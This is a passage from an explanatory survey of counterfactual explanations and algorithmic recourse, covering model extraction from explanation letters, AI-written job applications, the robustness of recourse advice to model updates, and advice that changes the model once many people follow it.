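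Counterfactuals reveal more than plain decisions do. Because the bank names the nearest accepted profile, anyone who reads the letter knows that the bank would reject every profile closer to the applicant's. But people can also combine plain decisions to infer others. If a bank with a linear rule rejects someone with four months and one card and accepts someone with six months and two cards, it must also accept someone with eight months and three cards, because going further in the same direction can't cross a straight boundary a second time.

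Otto and colleagues assume that every feature can take any value and that the bank always finds the exact nearest point. Their theorems don't cover real banks that use features applicants can't change, or the many that use search methods that find only a roughly nearest point.

### Copying more complicated models

Experiments on copying came before this theory. In the first study, *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020), Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs trained neural networks on three public datasets, then trained copies on the networks' decisions and counterfactuals. The table shows how often each copy agreed with the original network about new people when the copier didn't know the network's design.

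| What the network predicts | 250 people, with counterfactuals | Decisions only |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 92% | 81% (8,059 people) |
| Reoffending within two years | 91% | 85% (1,192 people) |
| Default on a credit card | 98% | 89% (4,948 people) |

Copies matched the original rule even more closely when each person received several different counterfactuals. The choice also helps applicants, since another option may suit them better than the one that looks easiest on paper.

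In *DualCF*, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) found a weakness in this method. Rejected applicants may be far from the boundary, while their counterfactuals are right next to it. A copy trained on both tends to have its boundary somewhere between them, so it accepts people whom the original would reject. *DualCF* corrects this by also training the copy on counterfactuals of the counterfactuals, which lie just on the rejected side. The resulting copies did better than earlier ones, especially when the copier could make only a few queries. However, *DualCF* needs a service that tells accepted people what would get them rejected, which a bank has little reason to offer.

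*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) showed that exact nearest counterfactuals can be used to efficiently copy a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, reports that this method can reproduce a tree exactly.

In these experiments, the copier could query the model about invented people. A loan applicant normally has to apply with their own record, so copying a bank's rule would require either a pool of letters sent to real applicants or an online eligibility checker that accepts any figures. Aïvodji and colleagues, and Wang, Qian and Miao, also trained the models they copied. Their results show how much counterfactuals can reveal about a model, but not how often anyone copies a lender's rule.

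### What protection costs honest applicants

The bank could limit how many explanations each person can get. Aïvodji and colleagues doubt that this would stop a determined copier, who needs few answers, can make the questions look ordinary and can spread them over several accounts. A limit also wouldn't protect a bank that reveals its rule in a single letter. And it would restrict honest applicants who want to compare plans, for example by asking whether two months of savings and one card would also be enough.

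Another option is to add a safety margin, which can also help keep advice valid if the model changes. Suppose the bank names the nearest point that scores 11 instead of 10, and so tells the applicant that five months and three cards would be enough. The difference is one month and two cards, which reveals the weights exactly as before. The threshold is harder to work out, but only for someone who doesn't know the margin.

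Otto and colleagues find that such robust counterfactuals double the number of questions a copier must ask when the distance measure adds up absolute changes, because the copier also has to ask whether the model accepts each starting profile. They regard this as extra privacy, but a bank that explains only rejections gains almost nothing, because anyone who receives an explanation already knows that the starting profile was rejected. The margin also requires more effort from the bank's applicants. If each month takes 3 units of effort and each card takes 1, the straight-line advice takes 4 units without the margin and 5 with it.

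The bank could also add random errors to its explanations. Oksuz and colleagues describe counterfactuals made with differential privacy, a technique that adds enough randomness to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. Copies trained on these counterfactuals were much less faithful, closer to copies trained on decisions alone. But small errors may not be enough. In one test on image classifiers, altering the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Copiers who get many answers can also average out the errors.

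If the letter contains an error, applicants can follow its advice and still not qualify. The bank can avoid this by only ever overstating the change required, but then everyone does more than necessary. A deliberately inaccurate letter would also be hard to reconcile with the European duty to explain the procedure the company actually applied.

A small fixed set of counterfactuals, like the capped set described earlier, reveals only a few accepted profiles, however many people apply. But the advice fits some applicants badly. Suppose the bank tells everyone that eight months of savings and one card would be enough. An applicant with one month of savings and four cards is one point short and could get the loan by saving for one more month. The bank's letter instead recommends seven more months, which takes 21 units of effort instead of 3.

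Explaining one feature at a time may be the least burdensome protection, since it slows copying of the rule and keeps letters simple. None of these measures prevents people from learning about the rule from the decisions themselves.

### Competitors and advisers

A competitor with a copy could avoid the expense of collecting years of repayment records. Aïvodji and colleagues made copies about as accurate as the originals when they had 1,000 counterfactuals and knew what kind of people the model was trained on. A company can put a watermark in its model, a hidden pattern that lets it recognise a copy, but this helps only if the copier lets other people use the copy, and a rival bank would use it internally. The rival would also inherit the original's mistakes, including any that arise because its customers differ from the people the original was trained on.

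An adviser with many clients needs the whole rule, while an applicant who has a counterfactual does not. Suppose working out the rule takes effort worth 100 units. No applicant would do that for a loan worth 15 units, but an adviser with 200 clients could recover the 100 units by charging each client half a unit. The clients could then prepare before applying for the first time.

This undermines the forms of partial secrecy discussed earlier. For example, the persuasion scheme of Harris and colleagues works only if applicants don't compare their letters, and an adviser would compare them. A bank that expects this should choose its rule as if it were going to publish it.

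Whether advisers encourage gaming probably depends on how they are paid. A broker who gets a commission on every approved loan has a reason to suggest opening two new credit cards, while a debt counsellor has more reason to suggest saving. The evidence on intermediaries is mostly about abuse, such as the fraudster in Kenya with 30 SIM cards and the Colombian officials who learned the eligibility formula.

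People who pool their letters also risk revealing private information. Anyone who reads "If you had held three credit cards instead of one" learns that the applicant has one card. Feature attributions can reveal more. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct a person's private features from their SHAP values, even if that person's record was not in the model's training data.

Counterfactuals can also reveal which past borrowers' data was used to train a model. On one home-equity dataset, an attack based on the distance between a person's data and their counterfactual correctly identified 5.1% of the people in the training data, while wrongly flagging 1% of those who weren't. In several tests on two other datasets, similar attacks did little better than guessing.

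### Applications written with language models

Language models have made résumé coaching almost free. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 57% of respondents said they had used AI to create their résumé, and notes that career coaches now recommend such tools.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com changed as language models spread. Before language models became common, making an application one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who spent more time on their applications tailored them more and were more likely to complete the job successfully. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether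 the worker they hired would succeed. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

To estimate the consequences, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because they paid less for the weaker workers they hired. Galdin and Silbert observed the loss of information on the site, but only simulated these effects on hiring. The simulation also leaves out any productivity gain from language models.

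In the field experiments in *Labor market signals*, language models improved applicants' cover letters but didn't lead to more interview invitations. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

Automatic screening may be easier to influence. Cohen and colleagues had several language models rewrite 50 résumés from people in the right occupation and 50 from people in a different one, then scored them with a program that compares a résumé's wording with the job advertisement. For a product manager job, the stronger models raised the unqualified group's scores to about the level of the qualified group's original résumés, while weaker models made little difference. A second rewrite by the same model hardly changed the score.

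Cohen and colleagues use this last result to make screening fairer. Under their scheme, the employer has its own language model rewrite every résumé and counts whichever version scores higher. This helps applicants who couldn't afford a good model and does little for those who already used one. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the same threshold keeps out all unqualified applicants with and without the scheme, the scheme never lowers the share of qualified applicants accepted or widens the gap between people with better and worse models.

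They tested this on 520 résumés, giving half of the applicants GPT-4o and the other half no model. For a design job, the share of qualified applicants accepted rose from 22% to 38%, and the gap between the two halves fell from 27 percentage points to 1. For a management job, the share rose from 11% to 14% and the gap fell from 10 points to 5. The gap was already small when the second half had GPT-4o-mini, a free model nearly as good for this purpose.

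The scheme assumes that language models change only the style of a résumé. Cohen and colleagues told the models not to add any facts, and checked a sample of the results. If an applicant's assistant invented work experience, the employer's second rewrite wouldn't remove it.

### Trying to detect language models

An employer might want to penalise applications that a language model wrote. However, Cui, Dias and Ye, who studied the introduction of an AI cover-letter tool, describe current detectors as unreliable. Recruiters who value a good letter more when a person wrote it therefore can't be sure which letters are human-written.

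Detectors can also give writers a reason to use language models more, as Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) show in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*. In their model, a writer decides how much of the work to give to a language model and how much to edit the result to avoid detection. Suppose the language model is thorough but uses many clichés, which the detector looks for. Without a detector, the writer does part of the work by hand, because editing out the clichés would take more effort than it is worth. With a detector, the writer has to edit them out anyway. Using the language model more then means removing a few more clichés, which the writer may find less of a burden than the harm those clichés would have done if left in the text.

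Other writers respond by using the language model less. Their text has fewer clichés but is less thorough, so it can be worse overall. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that both effects are possible but do not show that they are common. Their model also predicts that the penalised feature will become more frequent when language models become available and less frequent once people start looking for it. They found this pattern in the words used in scientific abstracts.

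### Assistants that act on explanations

None of these hiring studies gave applicants or their language models a counterfactual explanation, so the likely effects of one have to be inferred from the theory and from how people respond to other information.

An assistant can carry out some recommended changes much more easily than others. If a rejected applicant learns that mentioning project management would have been enough, an assistant can add the phrase in seconds. Adding it corrects an omission if the applicant has managed projects and is fraud if not. An assistant can fill in two credit card applications, but it can't save four months of living expenses for the applicant. Suppose it cuts the effort of opening the cards from 2 units to 0.2 and leaves the effort of saving at 12. Gaming then takes one sixtieth of the effort of improving, instead of one sixth.

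Assistants may also make fewer mistakes than people do. When participants in Kenya saw the formula, their imprecise responses probably limited the damage. An assistant that can calculate the best response would bring applicants closer to the standard model. This could help a bank that has raised its threshold to allow for gaming, since fewer qualified people would stop just short of it, but it would probably mean more defaults for a bank that hasn't.

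A company whose assistant has many users could see thousands of letters from the same lender. A few dozen well-chosen letters could be enough to copy a simple linear rule. Whether a company would combine its users' letters depends on its privacy rules and how it builds the assistant, and none of the works on copying or hiring discussed here documents a company doing so.

The assistant's advice also depends on what the applicant asks. If they ask for the easiest way to get approved, the answer is the two cards, but asking whether they can afford the loan gives the assistant a reason to look at their savings.

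## Advice that must survive a model update

The bank's letter assumes the rule will still be s + 2c ≥ 10 when the applicant comes back. Opening two cards might take a few weeks, but saving four more months of expenses could take two years, and the bank may refit its model several times in that period. An applicant who improves their finances is therefore more likely to face a changed rule than one who games the current rule.

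Let h₀ be the model the bank used when it wrote the letter, and h₁ the model in use when the applicant reapplies. Advice to reach features x′ is valid if h₁(x′) ≥ t, where t is the minimum score for acceptance. A method's validity is the share of people following its advice whom h₁ accepts.

Even if nobody has acted on any advice, h₁ can differ from h₀ for several reasons.

- The training of a neural network starts from random weights, so retraining it on the same data with another random seed changes some decisions.
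- The bank may correct errors in its records, or delete the records of customers who ask it to.
- The link between features and repayment may drift, for example in a recession.
- The bank may switch to another class of model, such as from a weighted sum to a neural network.

These reasons have different implications for the applicant. If only the seed has changed, a newly rejected applicant is as likely to repay as before, but after a recession the same person may really be a worse risk. (Advice can also change the model itself once many people follow it, which is a separate problem.)

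### How often updates invalidate advice

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) were the first to test whether advice still works after a model update, in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*. They trained a model on one set of data and computed advice for everyone it rejected. They then trained the same type of model, with the same settings, on newer or corrected data and counted how many of those people the new model would still reject after they followed the advice.

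On American bail records from 1978 and 1980, updating a logistic regression model invalidated 98% of the advice from Wachter and colleagues' method and 97% from Ustun and colleagues' method. Both the old and new models were at least 94% accurate. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the same update invalidated less than 1% of the advice.

On German credit data, where the update corrected coding errors, the pattern was reversed. The corrections invalidated 4% to 8% of the advice for logistic regression and more than a third for random forests. They also invalidated 96% of the advice from causal recourse for a random forest. A bank can't assume that its advice will survive an update just because its model is accurate or its causal graph is good.

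Part of the explanation is that the easiest change usually ends close to the decision boundary. Rawal and colleagues model advice as overshooting a straight boundary by a random distance that averages 1/ρ. If the boundary then moves by d against the applicants, without changing its slope, the share of advice that fails is

1 − e^(−ρd).

If the advice overshoots the threshold by half a point on average and the threshold then rises by half a point, 63% of the advice fails. The two-card advice has no overshoot, so any rise in the threshold would reverse the decision.

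### When the applicant's circumstances drift

Advice can also fail when the model stays the same. Suppose the applicant saves enough for eight months of expenses at today's prices, but rent and food prices rise 25% in the meantime. The savings then cover only 6.4 months, and the applicant scores 8.4.

De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) study this kind of drift in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*. They prove that nobody can calculate the best advice for a particular person at a later date unless that person's future is completely predictable. Otherwise, a bank can at best aim for advice that works on average for similar people. They also prove that for any fixed safety margin, some trend will eventually make it too small.

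They then added a trend in income to loan data and simulated applicants who acted late on the advice they received. They compared three standard methods, each with a smaller and a larger safety margin. At the start, 78% to 92% of the advice was valid, but fifty time steps later only 7% to 39% was. With a method that forecast the applicants' features, 72% was still valid, though results varied widely between runs. On data about reoffending, the forecast underestimated the trend, and by the end 78% of that method's advice was valid, compared with 87% for the best standard method.

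De Toni and colleagues point out that if the bank writes a new letter when the applicant returns, the new advice also takes time to follow. The applicant who comes back with 6.4 months of savings learns that another 1.6 months would be enough, but expenses may have risen again by the time they have saved that.

### Preparing for the worst case

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed advice that stays valid for a whole set of possible future models. Their method, called ROAR, chooses the features x′ that solve

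min over x′ of max over δ in Δ of [loss(h_δ(x′)) + λ · cost(x, x′)].

Here δ is a change to the model, Δ is the set of changes the bank wants to guard against, and the loss is larger the further the changed model h_δ is from accepting x′. λ is the weight on the applicant's effort. This is a minimax problem. For each piece of advice, the bank finds the change to the model that would do the most harm, then picks the advice for which that harm, together with the weighted effort, is smallest.

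The worst case is easy to find for a weighted sum. Let the score be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and suppose that each weight may shift by up to ε in either direction. A shift of δᵢ in weight i changes the score by δᵢxᵢ. The most harmful shift is −ε if xᵢ is positive and +ε if xᵢ is negative, and either way it takes ε|xᵢ| off the score. Adding this up over all features gives

worst-case score = score − ε(|x₁| + |x₂| + …).

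Robust advice is then the easiest change for which the worst-case score still reaches the threshold. With ε = 0.1 and the threshold fixed at 10, the loan example looks like this:

| Advice | Months saved, cards | Effort | Score today | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open two cards | 4, 3 | 2 | 10 | 9.3 |
| Open three cards | 4, 4 | 3 | 12 | 11.2 |
| Save four months | 8, 1 | 12 | 10 | 9.1 |
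| Save five months | 9, 1 | 15 | 11 | 10 |

Both forms of the original advice fail. To be safe, the applicant needs four cards instead of three, or nine months of savings instead of eight.

The easiest robust advice to follow is still to open cards. Robustness protects applicants from changes in the rule, but it doesn't make the bank recommend anything that helps them repay. In this example it even makes gaming slightly more attractive, because the worst-case rule, 0.9s + 1.9c ≥ 10, reduces the weight of savings by a tenth and the weight of cards by only a twentieth.

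The extra card also wouldn't help much if the bank found that cards don't improve repayment. If it cut their weight from 2 to 1, a change ten times as large as the ones it prepared for, the applicant with four cards would score 8 and the one with nine months of savings would score 10.

The effect of a given ε depends on the units. If the bank recorded savings in weeks instead of months, the applicant's four months would become about 17 weeks, and the same ε would take about 2 points off the two-card advice instead of 0.7. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore rescaled each continuous feature to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then set ε to 0.1.

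ROAR works out the most harmful shift for the current advice, adjusts the advice slightly to do better under that shift, and repeats until the result stops improving. The table compares ROAR with two earlier methods for logistic regression models. Effort is the sum of the changes in the rescaled features, and validity is measured under the updated model.

| Data for the updated model | Wachter and colleagues | Ustun and colleagues | ROAR |
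|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected German credit records | 54% (effort 1.02) | 53% (0.85) | 94% (3.13) |
| Small-business loans from a later period | 31% (3.57) | 16% (1.50) | 98% (3.14) |
| Students at a different Portuguese school | 29% (8.37) | 43% (5.29) | 67% (10.88) |

Robust advice required more than three times as much change as ordinary advice on the credit data. But on the business loans, it took slightly less effort to follow than advice from Wachter and colleagues' method and was still far more likely to work, so robustness doesn't always make advice harder to follow.

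For neural networks, ROAR first uses LIME to approximate the model near the applicant with a weighted sum. Advice based on this approximation can fail even before the model is updated. On the German credit data, 22% of the advice that Upadhyay and colleagues produced this way didn't work under the current network.

Shifting the weights directly is also a rather artificial way to simulate an update, since in practice the data change first and the weights follow. *RoCourseNet* (2022) searches for the most harmful shift in the training data, refits the model to it, and aims to produce advice that still works on the refitted model. But it trains the model and the advice together, so a bank that wants to keep its existing model can't use it.

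### What robustness costs at best

A step-by-step search that follows the slope of the worst-case score can stall where the slope changes suddenly, and so miss the best answer. The slope changes at a feature's average, which is zero after rescaling, because the most harmful shift in the feature's weight switches direction there. If the weight is 2 and ε is 0.1, raising the feature by one unit adds 2.1 to the worst-case score below the average but only 1.9 above it.

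Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari (2024), in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, deal with the kinks explicitly. Their algorithm finds the most harmful weights for the applicant's present features, then changes the feature that adds most to the score under those weights. It keeps changing that feature until further change isn't worth the effort or the feature reaches zero. If the feature reaches zero, the algorithm updates the harmful weights and chooses again. They prove that this gives the best possible robust advice for weighted sums and for models such as logistic regression that convert a weighted sum into a probability.

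An L∞ limit, which lets every weight shift by up to ε at once, is very cautious. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025) consider tighter limits in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*. Under an L1 limit, the shifts in all the weights can add up to at most ε. In the worst case, the whole shift falls on the weight of the feature with the largest value, which lowers the score by ε times that value. Under an L2 limit, the squared shifts can add up to at most ε², and the worst-case loss is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared feature values.

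For the two-card advice, with feature values of 4 and 3, the score falls by 0.7 under the L∞ limit, 0.5 under L2 and 0.4 under L1. These losses are similar because there are only two features. With 200 features that each have a value of 1, the losses would be 20, 1.4 and 0.1, respectively.

The algorithm for the tighter limits considers each feature in turn. It assumes that the whole shift falls on that feature's weight, either up or down, and finds the best advice for which that shift is the worst case. It then picks the best of these answers. Kyaw and colleagues state that this is optimal for every limit of this family except L∞, but their argument works only for L1. Under an L2 limit, putting the whole shift on the savings weight lowers the score for the two-card advice by 0.4, while spreading it over both weights lowers the score by 0.5.

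The experiments used the L1 version and measured the "price" of advice, which combines the applicant's effort with a penalty for falling short in the worst case. For logistic regression models on two lending datasets, guarding against L∞ changes raised the price by between 14% and 210% compared with L1. For neural networks, the price was about 20 to 450 times as high. Most of the difference arises because the same ε allows far more models under L∞, so the L1 advice protects against fewer of them.

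A fairer comparison keeps the limit the same and changes only the search. With an L1 limit and logistic regression, ROAR's price was 21% to 2,500% higher than the exact algorithm's, so part of the apparent cost of robustness came from a poor search.

Even when the method for finding advice is good, applicants have to do more if the bank wants more certainty that the advice will survive an update. Kayastha and colleagues tested advice on models trained on shifted data and found that the effort required can rise steeply as validity approaches 100%. Everyone has to do the extra work needed to protect the last few applicants, because nobody knows in advance who they will be.

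A bank that has some idea of its future model, for example because it plans to tighten its lending policy, can ask applicants to change less. Kayastha and colleagues let the bank choose a number β between 0 and 1, where 0 means trusting the forecast completely and 1 means preparing for the worst case. Compared with fully robust advice, advice that gave up a little protection was often much better suited to the forecast model. But advice that relied entirely on a wrong forecast did badly.

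### Probabilistic guarantees

Preparing for the worst case may be excessive, since a routine update is unlikely to shift every weight in the most harmful direction. A bank could instead look for advice that will probably remain valid.

One method, BetaRCE, retrains the model many times in ways the bank considers plausible, such as on resampled data, and counts how many of the new models would accept an applicant who follows the advice. The advice passes if the bank can then be confident enough that a large enough share of all such models would accept the applicant. Suppose the bank wants to be 95% sure that this share is at least 90%, and trains 32 models. If it initially treats every share as equally likely and all 32 models accept, it can be 95% sure that the true share is at least 91%, so the advice passes. If one model rejects, the figure drops to 86%, and the bank has to look for safer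 advice.

Another method, APΔS, makes small random changes to a network's weights instead of retraining it. It tests 1,378 changed networks and requires all of them to accept the applicant, which gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of such networks would. If the true share were below 99.5%, the chance of passing this test would be less than 0.995¹³⁷⁸, or about 0.1%. A third method, RNCE, gives a stronger guarantee that covers every change to the weights within a small range.

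Each probability applies only to models produced in the way the method assumed. A bank that is 95% sure its advice will still work after networks are retrained on resampled data can't assume the same probability for a new model it buys from a supplier.

Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, give up the guarantee for convenience. They also train a collection of models and record, for each person in the data, the average probability of a good outcome across these models. They then train a generative model to learn what people look like at each level of agreement. The bank can set the level for each letter without retraining anything, and the advice leads towards combinations of features that real people have. They acknowledge that nothing formally ensures the advice is valid, because its validity depends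 on how well the generative model has learned.

### Robust to which change?

Researchers had usually tested each method on the kind of update it was designed for, so the published scores didn't show which one a bank should use. In *Robust to Which Model Change?* (September 2026), Kostrzewa and Zięba tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones on the same updates.

They used four datasets, on home-equity credit, diabetes, breast cancer and wine quality, and trained five neural networks on each. For each network, they computed advice for up to 250 rejected cases and then kept that advice fixed. They also made 25 versions of each network for each of eight kinds of change, or 4,000 changed networks in all. None of the methods had access to these changed networks when producing advice.

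The kinds of change differed a good deal in how many decisions they affected.

| Change to the network | Test predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Resampled training data | 4.92% |
| Different size or depth | 4.69% |
| New random seed | 4.57% |
| Some training labels flipped | 3.69% |
| Different training settings | 3.10% |
| Data added | 2.18% |
| Data deleted | 1.87% |
| Small random shifts in the weights | 0.95% |

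The small shifts in weights, which most resemble what APΔS and RNCE guard against, affected the fewest predictions. Changing the seed affected almost five times as many, even though it adds no new information about anybody.

Besides ROAR and the three methods with guarantees, the comparison included RBR, which prepares for shifts in the data distribution, and RobX. RobX checks whether the current model would also accept people whose features differ slightly from the recommended ones. If the model would reject too many of them, RobX moves the advice towards a real person whom the model safely accepts. The two ordinary methods were Wachter and colleagues' and one whose advice is to become like the nearest accepted person in the data.

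The next table shows the share of requests that produced advice that was valid under both the original network and, on average, the changed ones. The figures in brackets are the average change the advice required per feature.

| Method | Home-equity credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52.0% (0.44) | 67.8% (1.16) |
| RBR | 65.2% (0.49) | 77.1% (1.10) |
| Nearest accepted person | 83.1% (0.86) | 94.8% (1.55) |
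| ROAR | 86.2% (0.48) | 94.6% (1.23) |
| APΔS | 93.8% (0.36) | 53.1% (0.69) |
| BetaRCE | 97.7% (0.92) | 97.0% (1.86) |
| RNCE | 99.2% (0.95) | 98.5% (1.57) |
| RobX, ordinary setting | 100.0% (0.96) | 99.9% (1.92) |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% (1.37) | 100.0% (2.62) |

Methods that do well against one kind of model change can fail against another. On the breast cancer data, 94% of the valid advice from APΔS stayed valid after small shifts in the weights, but only 11% did with a new random seed and 16% with a different network design. On the credit data, the same method did well overall and recommended the smallest changes of any method.

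This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which doesn't cover retraining. Two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights, since swapping two units inside a network changes the weights a lot without changing any prediction. Kostrzewa and Zięba first set the range for APΔS by giving each network a brief update on new data. When they instead compared networks trained from different starting points, the range on the breast cancer data became more than 80 times as wide, and the method found no advice for any of the people they tried.

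RNCE's advice survived retraining very well, although its guarantee doesn't cover retraining either. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained their networks and warn that retraining them differently could invalidate much of the same advice.

Scores can also make a method look better than it is by leaving out its failures. On the wine data, 93% of the ROAR advice that worked under the original network survived the changes. But more than a quarter of ROAR's advice hadn't worked under that network, so only 68% of requests produced advice that worked both before and after the changes.

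RobX was the most reliable, but on the credit data its ordinary setting required more than twice as much change as Wachter and colleagues' method. Its strict setting required three times as much, with almost no added benefit. The comparison also left out whether people can make the changes, how long the changes take, and whether applicants' own features drift in the meantime. It is good evidence about routine retraining, but not about how well the advice in a bank's letters would hold up in a recession.

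A bank can learn more by testing advice on its own model. It knows roughly how it will retrain the model, so it can do a few dozen retraining runs in advance and send only advice that still works on the resulting models. It can also remove one cause of failure by keeping the same random seed.

### Should the bank honour its old letters?

All of these methods treat the future model as outside the bank's control, but the bank trains that model and decides whom to apply it to. It could instead promise that anyone who follows the advice by a certain date will get the loan, even if the model has changed by then.

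Rawal and colleagues describe advice as a promise, and warn that a decision maker who breaks it harms applicants and loses credibility. Robust advice makes the promise easier to keep, but applicants have to do more to follow it. Suppose 100 people receive the letter about savings, and the next update would reject 20 of them if they saved for only four months. Robust advice makes all 100 save for a fifth month. This takes 300 units of effort in total, 240 of them from people who would have got the loan anyway. If the bank instead honours its original letters, nobody has to save for the fifth month, but the bank lends to 20 people whom its new model would reject.

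The cost to the bank depends on why the model changed. In the earlier example, an applicant with eight months of savings had a 90% chance of repaying, and a loan broke even at 80%. If the 20 people fail the new model only because it was trained with a different random seed, lending to them is still profitable on average. If a recession has cut their chance of repaying to 75%, the bank loses money on them. It is reasonable for the bank to bear that risk, up to a point, because it can spread the losses over many customers and has a better idea than any applicant of when its model will change.

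The promise would need an expiry date, and it should lapse if the applicant misses payments on other debts. The bank would also have to say whether it means eight months of expenses or a fixed sum, since that determines who bears the risk of rising prices. Some promises would be impossible to keep. A lender may have a legal duty to check that each borrower can afford the loan when it lends, and a university can't promise the same place to two people.

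A weaker commitment is to train the new model to accept people who followed the old advice. Kostrzewa and colleagues mention a method that adds past counterfactuals to the training data. This makes sense if the advice led to real improvement. But if the letters recommended opening credit cards, the method would train the new model to predict that people who open cards repay their loans.

König and colleagues' objection to such promises applies to the two-card letter. Honouring it would be a mistake under any model, because the applicant still has only a 70% chance of repaying. But if a bank knew it would have to honour whatever it wrote, it would have a strong reason to recommend saving instead.

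## Advice that defeats itself when many people follow it

A bank's own letters can also change its model. Suppose the bank sends the two-card letter to thousands of rejected applicants, and most of them open two cards. As before, a loan breaks even at 80%, and people with four months of savings and three cards repay 85% of the time if they had the cards all along, but 70% if they opened two because of the letter. If a share p of the people with this profile got there by following the letter, the repayment rate for the profile is

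0.85 − 0.15p,

which falls below 0.8 once p is more than a third.

The bank then refits its model to records in which cards hardly predict repayment any more, and the rule becomes s ≥ 8. The applicants who opened cards still have only four months of savings, so the bank rejects them again, while those who increased their savings to eight months get their loan. Under the new rule, the bank also rejects people who had three cards before any letter went out, although 85% of them would still repay.

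### Performative prediction

Prediction is performative when using a model changes the data that the model is later fitted to. Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out a theory of this in 2020. Let D(w) be the population after people have responded to a rule w. The theory has two definitions of a good rule:

- w is performatively stable if no other rule has a lower error on D(w).
- w is performatively optimal if no other rule v has a lower error on its own population, D(v).

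A decision maker that refits a stable rule gets the same rule back. In strategic classification, the decision maker looks for an optimal rule, which is the most accurate one after people have responded to it.

A stable rule need not be optimal. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, people who start at 0.6 or above are qualified, and nobody raises their score by more than 0.2. If the bank publishes a threshold of 0.75, everyone who starts between 0.55 and 0.75 moves up to 0.75. A quarter of these people are unqualified, so 5% of all decisions are wrong. The threshold is still stable under refitting, because a higher one would reject everyone clustered at 0.75, most of whom are qualified, and a lower one would accept the same people or more unqualified ones. The optimal threshold is 0.8, which would produce no errors.

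The rule s ≥ 8 may not be stable. It gives nobody a reason to open cards, so among new applicants, those with more cards will again repay more often. If the bank refits to recent records, it may well go back to s + 2c ≥ 10 and recommend cards again.

### When advice stays valid after a refit

König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the refitted model still accepts the people who followed it. Let L(x) be 1 if the original model accepts features x, and let Lₘ(x) be 1 if the refitted model does. The refit uses a mixture of original records, with share α, and records of people who acted on the advice, with share 1 − α. The advice is performatively valid for a group of people if

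Lₘ(x) ≥ L(x)

for all of their features x and every α from 0 to 1. The guarantee therefore has to hold however many people follow the advice. König and colleagues assume that both models are the best possible predictors for their data, and that the threshold stays the same.

The refitted model makes the same predictions about accepted profiles as the original if knowing whether someone acted on advice doesn't help predict repayment once their present features are known. Knowing this helps a great deal with the two-card letter, because it separates people who repay 70% of the time from those who repay 85%. It doesn't help with the savings letter, as long as people who saved because of the letter repay as often as others with the same savings.

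König and colleagues prove that advice can become invalid in this way only if the advice is to change an effect variable, or if an effect variable influenced who received the advice or what the advice was. Their proof assumes that no unrecorded factor influences more than one of the variables.

Their example of changing an effect variable is a closed psychiatric facility where patients can apply to spend a day outside. Staff want to know Y, how safe the patient is that day. They have a general risk score C and a quick examination E of the patient's mood, with higher numbers meaning safer in all three cases. The variables are related by

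Y = C + U and E = Y + V,

where U stands for influences such as the weather and V for chance differences in the examination, such as which questions come up. C, U and V each follow a standard bell curve, and a patient is safe to go out if Y ≥ 0.

The best estimate of Y is (C + E)/2, so a model that releases patients with at least a 50% chance of being safe will release those with C + E ≥ 0. A patient with C = −1 and E = 0 learns that an examination score of 1 would have been enough, and gets that score next time by giving different answers. But patients with C = −1 are safe on only 16% of days, whatever answers they give. If half of the patients with C = −1 and E = 1 got their score this way, the share of that group who are safe falls from 50% to 33%, and the refitted model rejects the whole group.

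This happens to every patient with C below zero who does only what the advice requires. Following it gets them to exactly 50%, so even a few such patients bring the profile below the threshold. Patients with C above zero still pass because they are safe on more than half of days anyway.

### Advice about causes can fail too

Recommending only changes to causes doesn't entirely solve the problem. In another example from König and colleagues, a company hires software engineers, half of whom have a degree. Applicants differ in their autonomy, which is unrecorded and spread evenly from 0 to 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without a degree are active there only if they are qualified.

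The company accepts applicants who have at least a 50% chance of being qualified. That includes everyone with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified, and everyone without a degree who is active on GitHub, all of whom are qualified. The people it rejects have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, so their autonomy is at most 0.55.

The company advises them to get a degree. Doing so makes about 18% of the group qualified, namely those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55. But on paper, the new degree holders look just like the earlier ones. Once they make up a fifth of applicants with a degree, only about 48% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree.

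Improvement-focused recourse recommends an action only if it gives the person at least a minimum chance of a good outcome. With a minimum of 50%, the individual version would avoid this mistake, because it takes the missing GitHub activity into account and puts the chance at 18%. The group version leaves out any feature that the degree might change, including GitHub activity, so it uses the 55% figure for degree holders in general and recommends the degree.

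The company could rule out both kinds of failure by ignoring GitHub activity in both its model and its advice. But this could make the model much less accurate, and the people who write the letters may have no say over the model.

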